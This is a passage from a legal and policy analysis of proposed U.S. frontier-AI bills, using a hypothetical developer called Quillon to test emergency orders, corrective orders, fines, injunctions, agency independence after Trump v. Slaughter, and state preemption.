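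Quillon would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless in a section about emergencies. Courts normally follow a statute's own definitions, but not always. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as using a chemical weapon, even though the statutory definition seemed to cover it, partly because people wouldn't ordinarily call it that. Judges would probably want some sign that the harm could come soon. It is unclear how soon, and three cases show why the answer matters.

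#### Stolen weights

Quillon discovers that a criminal group has copied the pathogen model's weights. The danger is clearly real and immediate, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order only if Quillon's own "development, deployment, or internal use" of the model presents the risk. Here the risk comes from the thieves' copy. An order stopping Quillon's customers from using the model wouldn't protect anyone from the group, and it wouldn't bind the thieves because they aren't acting in concert with Quillon.

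An order could still prevent a second theft. Section 8 allows restrictions that depend on "security measures," so the Secretary might forbid Quillon to use its other models until it had moved them to secure machines. Quillon could object that the weakness lies in how it stores the weights, and section 8 doesn't mention storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does. Adding "storage" to section 8 would remove this objection. An order would have been most useful months before the theft, when Quillon's security was already poor.

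#### A concealed evaluation failure

In this case, Quillon's managers leave the alarming test result out of their report and put the model on sale. An engineer sends the internal memo to the Under Secretary. Section 8 works well here because the model is in use, its help with pathogens is foreseeable, and a credible memo may be adequate evidence. The Secretary could suspend biology answers that day and let Quillon try to show that its filters work.

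If the filters do work, the case for an emergency order is weaker. Quillon has concealed something important, but the public isn't in imminent danger, and concealment alone doesn't justify such an order. The Secretary may also have to warn Quillon first, because the bill waives notice only when the danger is too imminent to allow it and makes no exception for the fear that managers will delete more memos.

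#### Slow erosion of safeguards

Over a year, Quillon lets the number of customers exempt from its biology filters grow from 200 to 9,000. Two of the people who maintained the filters leave, and the company doesn't replace them. Filter updates that used to take a week now take two months. Nobody has misused the model yet, and no single change looks alarming.

Suppose all this raises the chance of a catastrophic attack to 1 percent a month. Over a year that is about 11 percent, which is far too high. But the danger on any given day is hardly different from the day before, and Quillon's lawyers would ask what emergency had suddenly begun. The Secretary could either rely on the literal definition and hope that a judge agreed, or wait for something worse to happen, and neither option is attractive. If officials stretch "imminent" to cover gradual decline, developers will have good reason to fear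 the emergency power, and courts may narrow it for the cases that really are urgent.

A smaller developer could weaken its safeguards with even less scrutiny. If Quillon were in the middle tier, where developers have auditors but no licensed assessor, it could rewrite its framework each time it weakened a safeguard and still pass every audit.

The NRC has dealt with a decline of this kind. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but the NRC could act because its rule covers potentially hazardous conditions as well as violations. The plant didn't restart until 1989, after the owner had replaced managers and retrained its staff.

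### The missing corrective order

In its summary of the original bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no order that the government could issue before a catastrophic risk becomes imminent. Section 8 mentions corrective action only as something an emergency order must describe.

Trahan's revision would be the natural place to add that power. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither that article nor Lau and colleagues' account of the revision mentions corrective orders. Outside Congress, too, the focus has been on stopping models. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asks in its roadmap for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

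A corrective power modeled on banking law could be quite short:

> The Under Secretary may order a frontier developer to correct its safeguards by a stated date if, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Under Secretary finds that the safeguards do not reduce catastrophic risk as far as feasible at reasonable cost. The order may restrict the development, storage, deployment or internal use of a frontier model until the developer has done so. The Under Secretary need not find that the risk is imminent.

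Quillon's poor security would be a good first case. After Quillon reports on March 31 that it plans to change nothing, the Under Secretary sends notice of the proposed order in early April and holds a hearing in May. In June an order gives Quillon 60 days to protect the weights as its assessor recommended. If a spy gets into the network before then, the Secretary can still use section 8. Most developers would probably agree to fix the problem long before a hearing, as most banks do, because they could then help write the terms.

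Developers could fairly complain that a phrase like "reasonable cost" is so broad that officials could use it to run their companies. Banks have long made the same complaint about the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice." In October 2025, two federal bank regulators proposed defining it more narrowly so that examiners would focus on material financial harm and spend less time criticizing paperwork. An AI statute could limit the same problem by requiring the Under Secretary to name the disaster that the deficiency makes more likely and explain how it does so.

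Corrective orders can also take too long. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and enter patients' lungs. The Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to repair or replace a dangerous device, or refund its price, after a hearing. In May 2022, when many patients were still waiting for new machines, the agency told Philips it was considering such an order. The dispute ended in a court-approved settlement in April 2024. A frontier model could be obsolete much sooner, so the statute should set deadlines for the hearing and the decision. Ninety days from notice to order would be demanding, but the Under Secretary would usually have an assessor's report at the start.

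## Penalties and the courts

A corrective order achieves little if a company can ignore it without serious consequences. Congress can back these orders with fines, court injunctions, criminal charges, penalties on individual executives and the loss of permission to operate. The pending bills rely mainly on fines, which are small compared with what a leading developer earns.

| Bill | Ordinary violation | Defying an emergency order | Prison | Who imposes the fine |
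|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day | Up to 10 years for willfully defying an emergency order | A court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $20 million a day | None | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a hearing |
| Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | No emergency orders | None | Not stated |

The Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, sets a minimum fine and no maximum, so a court could in theory scale the fine to the company's size. The Eighth Amendment would still bar a fine grossly out of proportion to the offense.

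The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists what the Secretary must weigh in setting a fine, including the gravity of the violation, the company's record, and whether it came forward voluntarily. It also excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act has no such list and doesn't specify how to count violations. If an order suspended both sales and internal use of Quillon's pathogen model and Quillon continued both, the government would probably count two violations a day, and Quillon would argue there was only one.

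### Ten million dollars a day

Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a single violation of an emergency order would be at most $450 million if the violation lasted 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about $184 million a day. At that rate, a company that kept selling for 45 days would take in about $8.3 billion and keep about 95 percent of it after the fine. The kill switch bill's maximum fine of $900 million would leave it with 89 percent.

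A fine of $450 million would have nearly doubled Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. But a company that can raise money easily can absorb such a loss. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised over $107 billion around its stock market debut in November, which valued it at about $2 trillion.

The value of reaching the market first is harder to measure. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Suppose Quillon beats its rival by three weeks and wins customers who spend $40 million a year. If their spending grew that fast, it would reach $360 million a year after one year. Violating one ordinary duty for those three weeks would cost at most $21 million, and defying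 an emergency order would cost $210 million. Few customers will keep increasing their spending ninefold, and many can switch models easily, so this example is close to the most a three-week lead could be worth.

The chance of getting caught matters too. If Quillon hides its test result and thinks the government has a one-in-four chance of finding out and winning in court, a $21 million fine has an expected cost of about $5 million. To deter Quillon, the fine would have to be at least four times what it gains by hiding the result. Detection is less of a problem for an emergency order, since officials can usually see whether a model is still on sale.

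Fines aren't the only reason companies obey. Anthropic complied with the June letter within hours, although it disagreed with it. Now that the company is listed, open defiance could also frighten investors, and a 1 percent fall in a $2 trillion company costs shareholders $20 billion. Suppliers also have reason to obey, since a cloud company that knowingly helped Quillon run a suspended model would face the same penalty of $10 million a day. But these pressures work best against public defiance, and much less well against an unreported incident or a weak safeguard that nobody outside the company has noticed.

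### Fines as a share of revenue

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. A penalty of $10 million a day for one continuing violation would reach that amount in 150 days, while a penalty of $1 million a day would take more than four years.

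A fine set as a percentage of revenue keeps up with a growing company without Congress having to amend the law, but using the previous year's revenue creates a lag. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A European fine this year would be based on the much smaller 2025 figure, so the maximum would probably be well under $200 million. Using revenue from the latest four quarters would mostly fix the lag. The fixed minimum is also useful, because 3 percent of revenue wouldn't deter a developer like Quillon that has spent billions but has barely started selling.

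Congress could also tie the fine to what the developer gained by breaking the law. In the most serious securities cases, a court can already set the penalty at the violator's gross gain if that is more than the fixed amount. But if a developer launched a model three weeks early, it would be difficult to prove how much of its revenue came from the early launch.

### Injunctions and contempt

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fines until it complies, or jail the people responsible. An injunction therefore works better than a capped daily fine against a company willing to pay the fine.

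Judges normally grant an injunction only if the harm would otherwise be irreparable and other remedies would be inadequate. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act removes both conditions for emergency orders. Once the government shows that someone has violated such an order or is about to, the court must order compliance. The bill also allows injunctions to enforce ordinary duties, but it doesn't remove the conditions there, so a judge would probably apply the usual test.

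Even an injunction can take time to change a rich company's behavior. In 2021 a federal judge in California ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying. After appeals, the order took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting purchases, which made the links nearly pointless. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, barred the commission and referred the company and one of its executives to prosecutors. An order requiring Quillon to pass a named test would be much harder to evade than an order to "improve its filters", which would invite the same sort of partial compliance.

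### Prison and the people in charge

Shareholders pay a company's fines, so the people who decide to break the law may hardly notice them. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company. Their share of a $450 million fine would be $45 million, or 0.03 percent of a stake worth nearly $150 billion, so a prison sentence would matter to them much more.

The FRONTIER Act's prison term applies to anyone who willfully violates an emergency order or "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. It would clearly apply to a chief executive who received the order and told staff to keep the model running. The act also sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million, but a general federal sentencing law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime, and the act doesn't exempt its offenses from that law. If a jury found that Quillon had gained $300 million from a violation, the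 fine could reach $600 million.

The criminal clause is harder to enforce when the order is provisional, because no court can ordinarily review such an order until the Secretary issues a final one. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had broken wartime price controls, although they could not challenge the controls at their trial. The Court relied on their earlier chance to challenge the controls in a special court. An executive who defied a provisional order in its first week would have had no such chance, and so would have a fairly good constitutional defense. Letting a judge review the order within days would make the criminal penalty fairer and easier to defend against a constitutional challenge.

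Breaking the FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties isn't a crime. A manager who lied in a confidential incident report could still face up to five years in prison under the general law against false statements to the government, but it would be hard to show that any particular executive knew a report was false. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports. One who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to ten years. The bill requires the outside auditor and the licensed assessor to sign their work, but it doesn't require anyone at the developer to sign. Requiring Quillon's chief executive to certify its safety reports would be an easy fix, though it might also lead the company's lawyers to make the reports vaguer.

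Congress can also let a regulator remove an executive from the industry, as bank regulators already can. In January 2020 John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's unauthorized accounts. None of the three bills would allow anything similar.

### Losing permission to operate

Revoking a company's license threatens all of its revenue, but it can be too severe to use. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. It gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Suspending one model, or barring a developer from training a larger one, is a more credible threat because officials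 can undo it.

The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement is weaker than a license because the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject or revoke a filing on safety grounds. A developer that files its details and pays its fee can stay registered while it violates the rest of the act.

### Who can sue

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the agency that makes the rules can't go to court to enforce them. The bill gives the U.S. attorney general the power to sue for fines and injunctions. If the Under Secretary found that a developer had hidden an incident and referred the case to the Justice Department, the department could decline to act or never respond. Nobody else can sue to enforce an emergency order, so if the department refused, the Commerce Secretary's order would be legally binding but no court would enforce it.

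The Justice Department sometimes declines a case for good reasons, such as weak evidence or more urgent work. It can also help keep the government's legal arguments consistent. But its priorities may have little to do with AI safety, and its lawyers would need time to learn the subject.

State attorneys general provide a partial substitute. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary of the original bill that they can opt in to receive reports and can enforce both the ordinary duties and those connected with licensed assessors. A developer could therefore face enforcement by any of the 50 states as well as the federal government. The states would be enforcing a federal standard, so this could coexist with the bill's limits on new state rules.

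However, the federal government can take over a state's case. A state must normally notify the U.S. attorney general before it sues, and once the attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's suit stops. Section 4 also bars new state suits during a federal one, but the clause cites the wrong subparagraph, so a state might argue that the clause has no effect. A U.S. attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it for a small sum. The state could resume its suit only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. This tactic would be much harder if a judge had to hear from the states and then find any federal settlement adequate.

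Congress could also give the agency independent litigating authority, meaning the right to sue through its own lawyers. Section 16 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is a useful model. The commission must notify the attorney general before it sues for a civil penalty. If the attorney general doesn't bring the case within 45 days, the commission can do so in its own name. In some other cases, including many in which it seeks an injunction, it doesn't have to wait.

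The same clause would work well for the Under Secretary's ordinary cases, but a provisional emergency order lasts only 45 days and would expire just as the waiting period ended and the government could enforce it. A one-day wait would be more sensible for these orders. Independent authority to sue would also require money for trial lawyers, and the president could still tell an agency under presidential control not to sue.

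### When an agency can impose its own fines

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this right extended to a hedge fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined $300,000 for fraud after an in-house hearing. The Court reasoned mainly that a civil penalty punishes and that courts of law have traditionally imposed such penalties. It also found support for its conclusion in the claim's resemblance to ordinary fraud.

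The ruling cast doubt on the power of many other agencies to impose fines themselves. The Court clarified what they can still do in *FCC v. AT&T* on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four wireless carriers a total of nearly $200 million over their handling of customers' location data. AT&T and Verizon paid, then argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury. CNA's *US Supreme Court backs FCC in clash with wireless carriers over fines* reports that they lost, eight to one.

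The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how FCC fines differ from the SEC's. The SEC could collect its fines by taking a violator's wages. If a company refuses to pay an FCC fine, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one. Until the department proves its case, the fine doesn't bind the company or earn interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the company in other matters.

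The FRONTIER Act raises no serious problem under these rulings because the government would have to go to court to collect any fine. A jury could decide whether Quillon broke the law, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) a judge could then set the amount.

The kill switch bill is more open to challenge. It lets the Homeland Security Secretary "assess" up to $20 million a day after a hearing, but doesn't specify how the government collects if the company refuses to pay. If the assessment is binding, a developer would invoke *Jarkesy*. The government could respond with *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed in-house fines for breaking a new kind of workplace safety duty. A duty to keep a working off switch is also new and looks nothing like fraud. But the Court in *Jarkesy* put so much weight on the penalty itself that this argument might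 well fail.

The sponsors could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's system, but a developer could then refuse to pay and wait. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now do this and that agencies may depend more on the Justice Department, though some commentators think the increase will be small. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ’s Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that the department had not issued a formal enforcement policy in response. The sponsors could instead let the company choose between the agency's hearing and a jury. Some developers would probably choose the hearing because it would be cheaper and keep more of their secrets out of a public courtroom.

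The jury requirement in *Jarkesy* applies to monetary penalties. An agency can generally still order a developer to repair a filter or suspend a model without going to court, because judges have traditionally granted such remedies without a jury. Only the fine for disobeying the order would be left to a court.

### How closely judges look

A developer that challenges a final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether they would have made the same decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, partly because officials had never considered simply requiring airbags.

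Suppose the Secretary suspends Quillon's model because it can help a layperson grow a pathogen, and Quillon shows that eight other models give the same help. Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Fable 5. The Secretary could answer that Quillon's model is easier to use or reaches more people, and a judge would probably accept that if the test results supported it. If the Secretary ignored the comparison, the order could fail in court even if the model was dangerous.

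Courts defer to agencies on how much to study, as they do on technical facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to study a project's environmental effects. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would still decide independently whether the danger from Quillon's model counts as "imminent."

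A stay suspends an order while the case continues. Normally a judge weighs whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect others and the public. The FRONTIER Act appears to be stricter, because it allows a judge to stay a final order only after determining that the order is unlawful. If an order kept a developer's model off the market, a judge who thought the developer would probably win, but needed another month to be sure, might have to leave the order in place for that month. Congress could avoid this result and keep most of the Act's caution by allowing a stay when the developer is likely to win and the judge finds that the public would be safe in the meantime.

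The kill switch bill keeps the ordinary test for a stay and sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A developer can first ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days counts as a refusal. The Secretary can act only after a covered incident has occurred, which would often make the court's task easier, because judges are better at checking whether something happened than at judging a forecast. But this limit would also make the bill of little use against Quillon's pathogen model until someone had misused it.

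Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court in Washington to block any other restriction imposed on that ground. If the act had been in force in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export-control letter was unenforceable. The government would probably have replied that it was acting against foreign military intelligence, not a catastrophic risk. Courts can reject a contrived explanation, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it blocked a citizenship question on the census. But they need evidence of the real reason, and Lutnick's letter gave hardly any reasons.

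## Who should hold the powers, and the case against granting them

A court can strike down a bad order, but it can't choose which model to restrict or make an agency act against a dangerous one. Whichever official Congress names will make those decisions, and the pending bills name different officials.

| Possible holder | Proposal | How the official gets the job | Who can dismiss the official |
|---|---|---|---|
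| Commerce Secretary | FRONTIER Act, for emergency orders | President nominates, Senate confirms | President |
| Under Secretary for AI Security | FRONTIER Act, for rules and assessors' licenses | Commerce Secretary appoints | Commerce Secretary, and perhaps the president directly |
| Homeland Security Secretary | AI Kill Switch Act | President nominates, Senate confirms | President |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | American AI Security Act, for reviews before release | President nominates, Senate confirms | President |
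| Multi-member commission | None of the main bills | President nominates, Senate confirms | Almost certainly the president, since June 2026 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary in an emergency. Suppose the Under Secretary's staff test Quillon's filters and find they block pathogen requests. The Secretary could still suspend the model, and the House bill wouldn't require anyone to tell Congress that the department's own experts disagreed. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress the Under Secretary's written advice with each order would fix this.

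A cabinet secretary can act quickly and get help from other departments. But the Commerce Secretary's job also includes promoting American business, which could conflict with regulating AI developers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it favored promotion over safety.

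The NSA has skilled hackers and staff with security clearances. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, who would give the agency its review power, thinks private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for that work. Its reviewers might therefore be reluctant to have that ability removed, even though it is dangerous to the public. The NSA also isn't an obvious judge of pathogens. Quillon would struggle to contest a finding that its lawyers weren't cleared to read.

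A bipartisan commission would probably act more slowly than a cabinet secretary but change policy less from one president to the next. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a cabinet-level, independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But since June, Congress has had much less power to make such an agency independent.

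### Appointment and removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Under the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress can let a department head, a court or the president alone appoint them.

The Under Secretary for AI Security would be an inferior officer. A developer would probably lose if it challenged a rule on the ground that someone with so much power needs Senate confirmation. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a panel of health experts, whose recommendations bind private insurers, were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would be safer from that challenge if it expressly let the Secretary review the Under Secretary's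 rules. Congress could also require Senate confirmation, as it does for the Commerce under secretaries who run export controls and technical standards. Senators could then question a nominee about ties to developers, though the post might stay empty for months.

The power to remove an agency's leaders matters more to its independence. For decades, Congress let presidents dismiss members of many commissions only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to control anyone else who uses it.

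The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Court described executive power broadly enough to include issuing regulations for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing in the government's name. An AI regulator would need at least some of those powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss the members of a commission that could direct Quillon.

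The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition." A new AI agency would have no comparable tradition. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because the Court faulted the administration for not letting the dismissed official argue her case.

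Congress might try to protect the Under Secretary from removal instead, because the Court didn't decide whether inferior officers can have that protection. Its earlier cases allowed it for those with limited duties and no policymaking role, and an Under Secretary who writes rules for an industry would hardly fit that description.

Congress can still make a commission harder for one party to control by requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a five-member commission needed four votes, the minority party's two members could block a politically motivated order. But a president who opposed regulation could dismiss those two members, leave their seats empty and stop the commission from acting. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. A commission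 with emergency powers would need an exception to these rules, perhaps letting the chair act alone for a week.

A body that only investigates has a better claim to independence. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies to help it with its own functions. Congress could therefore follow the aviation model, with a regulator under the president's control and separate investigators who report on AI incidents and how the regulator handled them.

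### Power over other agencies

If Congress divides the powers among several agencies, a developer may receive conflicting instructions. Suppose Homeland Security tells Quillon to keep every customer's prompts for an investigation into pathogen requests, while an FTC privacy order requires the company to delete them within 30 days.

A coordinating body could prevent this if other agencies had a legal duty to consult it before acting. The duty needs a deadline, or the coordinator could block an agency by not replying. The FRONTIER Act requires consultation only within the Commerce Department. Gottheimer's bill goes further by having Commerce write its rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

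Budget review gives a coordinator some leverage over agencies that consult it and then do as they please. The White House drug policy office, which Congress created in 1988, must certify whether each agency's budget request is large enough for the national drug strategy. In 1997 its director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's request and asked it to add about $140 million. The refusal embarrassed the Pentagon but didn't oblige it to add the money.

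Someone also has to settle conflicts that consultation doesn't resolve. A statute could give a named official five days to decide which of the two orders to Quillon prevails, and protect the company from penalties for violating the other in the meantime. *Slaughter* makes such disputes easier to settle, because a president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner who refuses to compromise. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory basis, so it depends on the president's willingness to use that power.

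### The exclusivity clause

Congress can also prevent conflicts by allowing only one legal process for imposing a given type of restriction. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act does this for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, including those the president imposes. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8.

Whether the clause applies depends on the official's reason for acting. Commerce could still use export controls to stop a Chinese company from copying Quillon's model, and the Pentagon could still drop Quillon over a contract dispute. But neither could use those powers on the grounds that the model was about to help someone release a pathogen. The government would therefore have fewer tools against the worst dangers than against lesser ones.

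When the developer is American, the government loses little by this. Officials could act almost as fast, because a provisional order can take effect the same day. They would mainly lose the ability to act without giving reasons, holding a hearing or setting an end date.

Foreign developers are a bigger problem. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, which would include a Chinese company with American customers. Suppose that company's model is giving terrorists usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Commerce could send an emergency order, which the company might ignore. The Treasury could do more by cutting off the company's payments under emergency economic powers, but section 8(l) would forbid that if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. The sponsors should exempt foreign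 developers beyond the reach of American courts.

The clause also has no exception for the government's own computers. If Homeland Security told civilian agencies to disconnect Quillon's model because of the pathogen risk, Quillon could argue that the directive limited its deployment. A court would probably reject that reading, but adding a sentence that exempts government computers would rule it out.

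Congress has tried to bind presidents like this before. In 1978 it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance inside the country. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush had the NSA intercept some international communications without the court orders that the 1978 act required. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly permitted this when it authorized military force, and that the president had inherent power to do it anyway. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring an express statute for any further exception, a rule much like the one in section 8(l). The Supreme Court never ruled on the program.

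Section 8(l) would probably work better than the 1978 clause because a developer would know that the government had restricted its model, so it could sue. People under secret surveillance usually couldn't sue because they couldn't prove they were under surveillance. A president could still argue that Section 8(l) unconstitutionally limits the power to defend the country against an attack, and that argument would be strongest during an attack.

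The clause may also conflict with later laws. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first and the kill switch bill a year later, a shutdown order from Homeland Security might be invalid because the second law didn't mention section 8. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress can't bind a later one, which can change a law by implication. But judges would have to work out what Congress meant while the model kept running. A cross-reference to section 8 in the kill switch bill would prevent the dispute.

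### State laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing some duties of their own. Such preemption has divided Congress since at least July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on June 16.

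The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date. No state could adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies that only use AI, and protections for children. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets.

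California could argue that SB 53 isn't "new" under the bill, since it is already in force. If a court disagreed, the state would lose its law as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have another year to publish the frameworks the bill requires. Section 9 also protects everyone who builds an AI model, including companies below the federal computing threshold, so a state couldn't require such a company to report a dangerous incident even though federal law wouldn't either. Congress could avoid both gaps by displacing a state duty only when a matching federal duty applies to the same company.

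On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let more protective state laws survive. Amodei now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. This is a change from Anthropic's October draft, which would have preempted some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that preemption contradicted the company's June statement.

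If federal law sets a floor that states may exceed, it needs a test for which state rules are more protective. California's usual deadline for incident reports is longer than the FRONTIER Act's, but it shrinks to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the 24-hour deadline. Federal medical privacy law handles this problem by requiring courts to compare state and federal rules one provision at a time.

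Technology companies want a single national standard because complying with many different laws is expensive. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 of these enacted in 2025, but only three states have frontier safety laws. The few companies that train frontier models can afford to comply with three similar laws, though they could fairly complain about fifty different ones.

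### What the case for directive power assumes

Anyone who wants to give a federal agency power over frontier developers has to believe five things:

- Lawsuits after a disaster won't make developers careful enough.
- Officials can judge models well enough to improve on the developers' own decisions.
- They will use the power against dangerous models, and not against companies the president dislikes.
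- The rules won't mainly protect the largest developers from competition.
- The added safety is worth any ground the United States loses to China.

Critics have a serious objection to each.

### Leaving it to the courts

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, they would have good reason to prevent it, and officials would not need to know which safeguard was best. A jury could still hold a company liable even if the company had won over its regulator. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about a risk than the government does, as they do with frontier AI.

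Shavell also explained that liability fails when a company can't pay for the whole harm or expects to escape a lawsuit, because it then has too little reason to prevent the harm. In the earlier example of a 10 percent chance of a $130 billion attack, the expected harm is $13 billion. If Quillon is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. Anthropic, with a market value of about $2 trillion, could pay for the full $130 billion in harm, so liability should influence it more.

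The victims would also have to prove that the attackers used Quillon's model and would have failed without it. Quillon would argue that the attackers' crime was the real cause. *Garcia*, the chatbot suicide case, ended in a settlement, so it is weak evidence of how courts would handle a massacre.

Congress can regulate developers and also leave them liable in court. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable state laws, so ordinary negligence suits against developers should still be possible, and a regulator's inspections would help victims prove their cases. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with the new safety rules. The bill should say so expressly, because a developer will otherwise tell the jury that the government had approved its precautions. The bill also gives licensed assessors near-total immunity, which weakens liability where it might have been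 especially useful.

### Staff and expertise

A regulator could easily know too little to use its powers well. The testing center's small budget and turnover of directors add to this concern. The people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, which pay far more than the government. An agency a year behind the technology might make companies run last year's tests while a new danger went unexamined.

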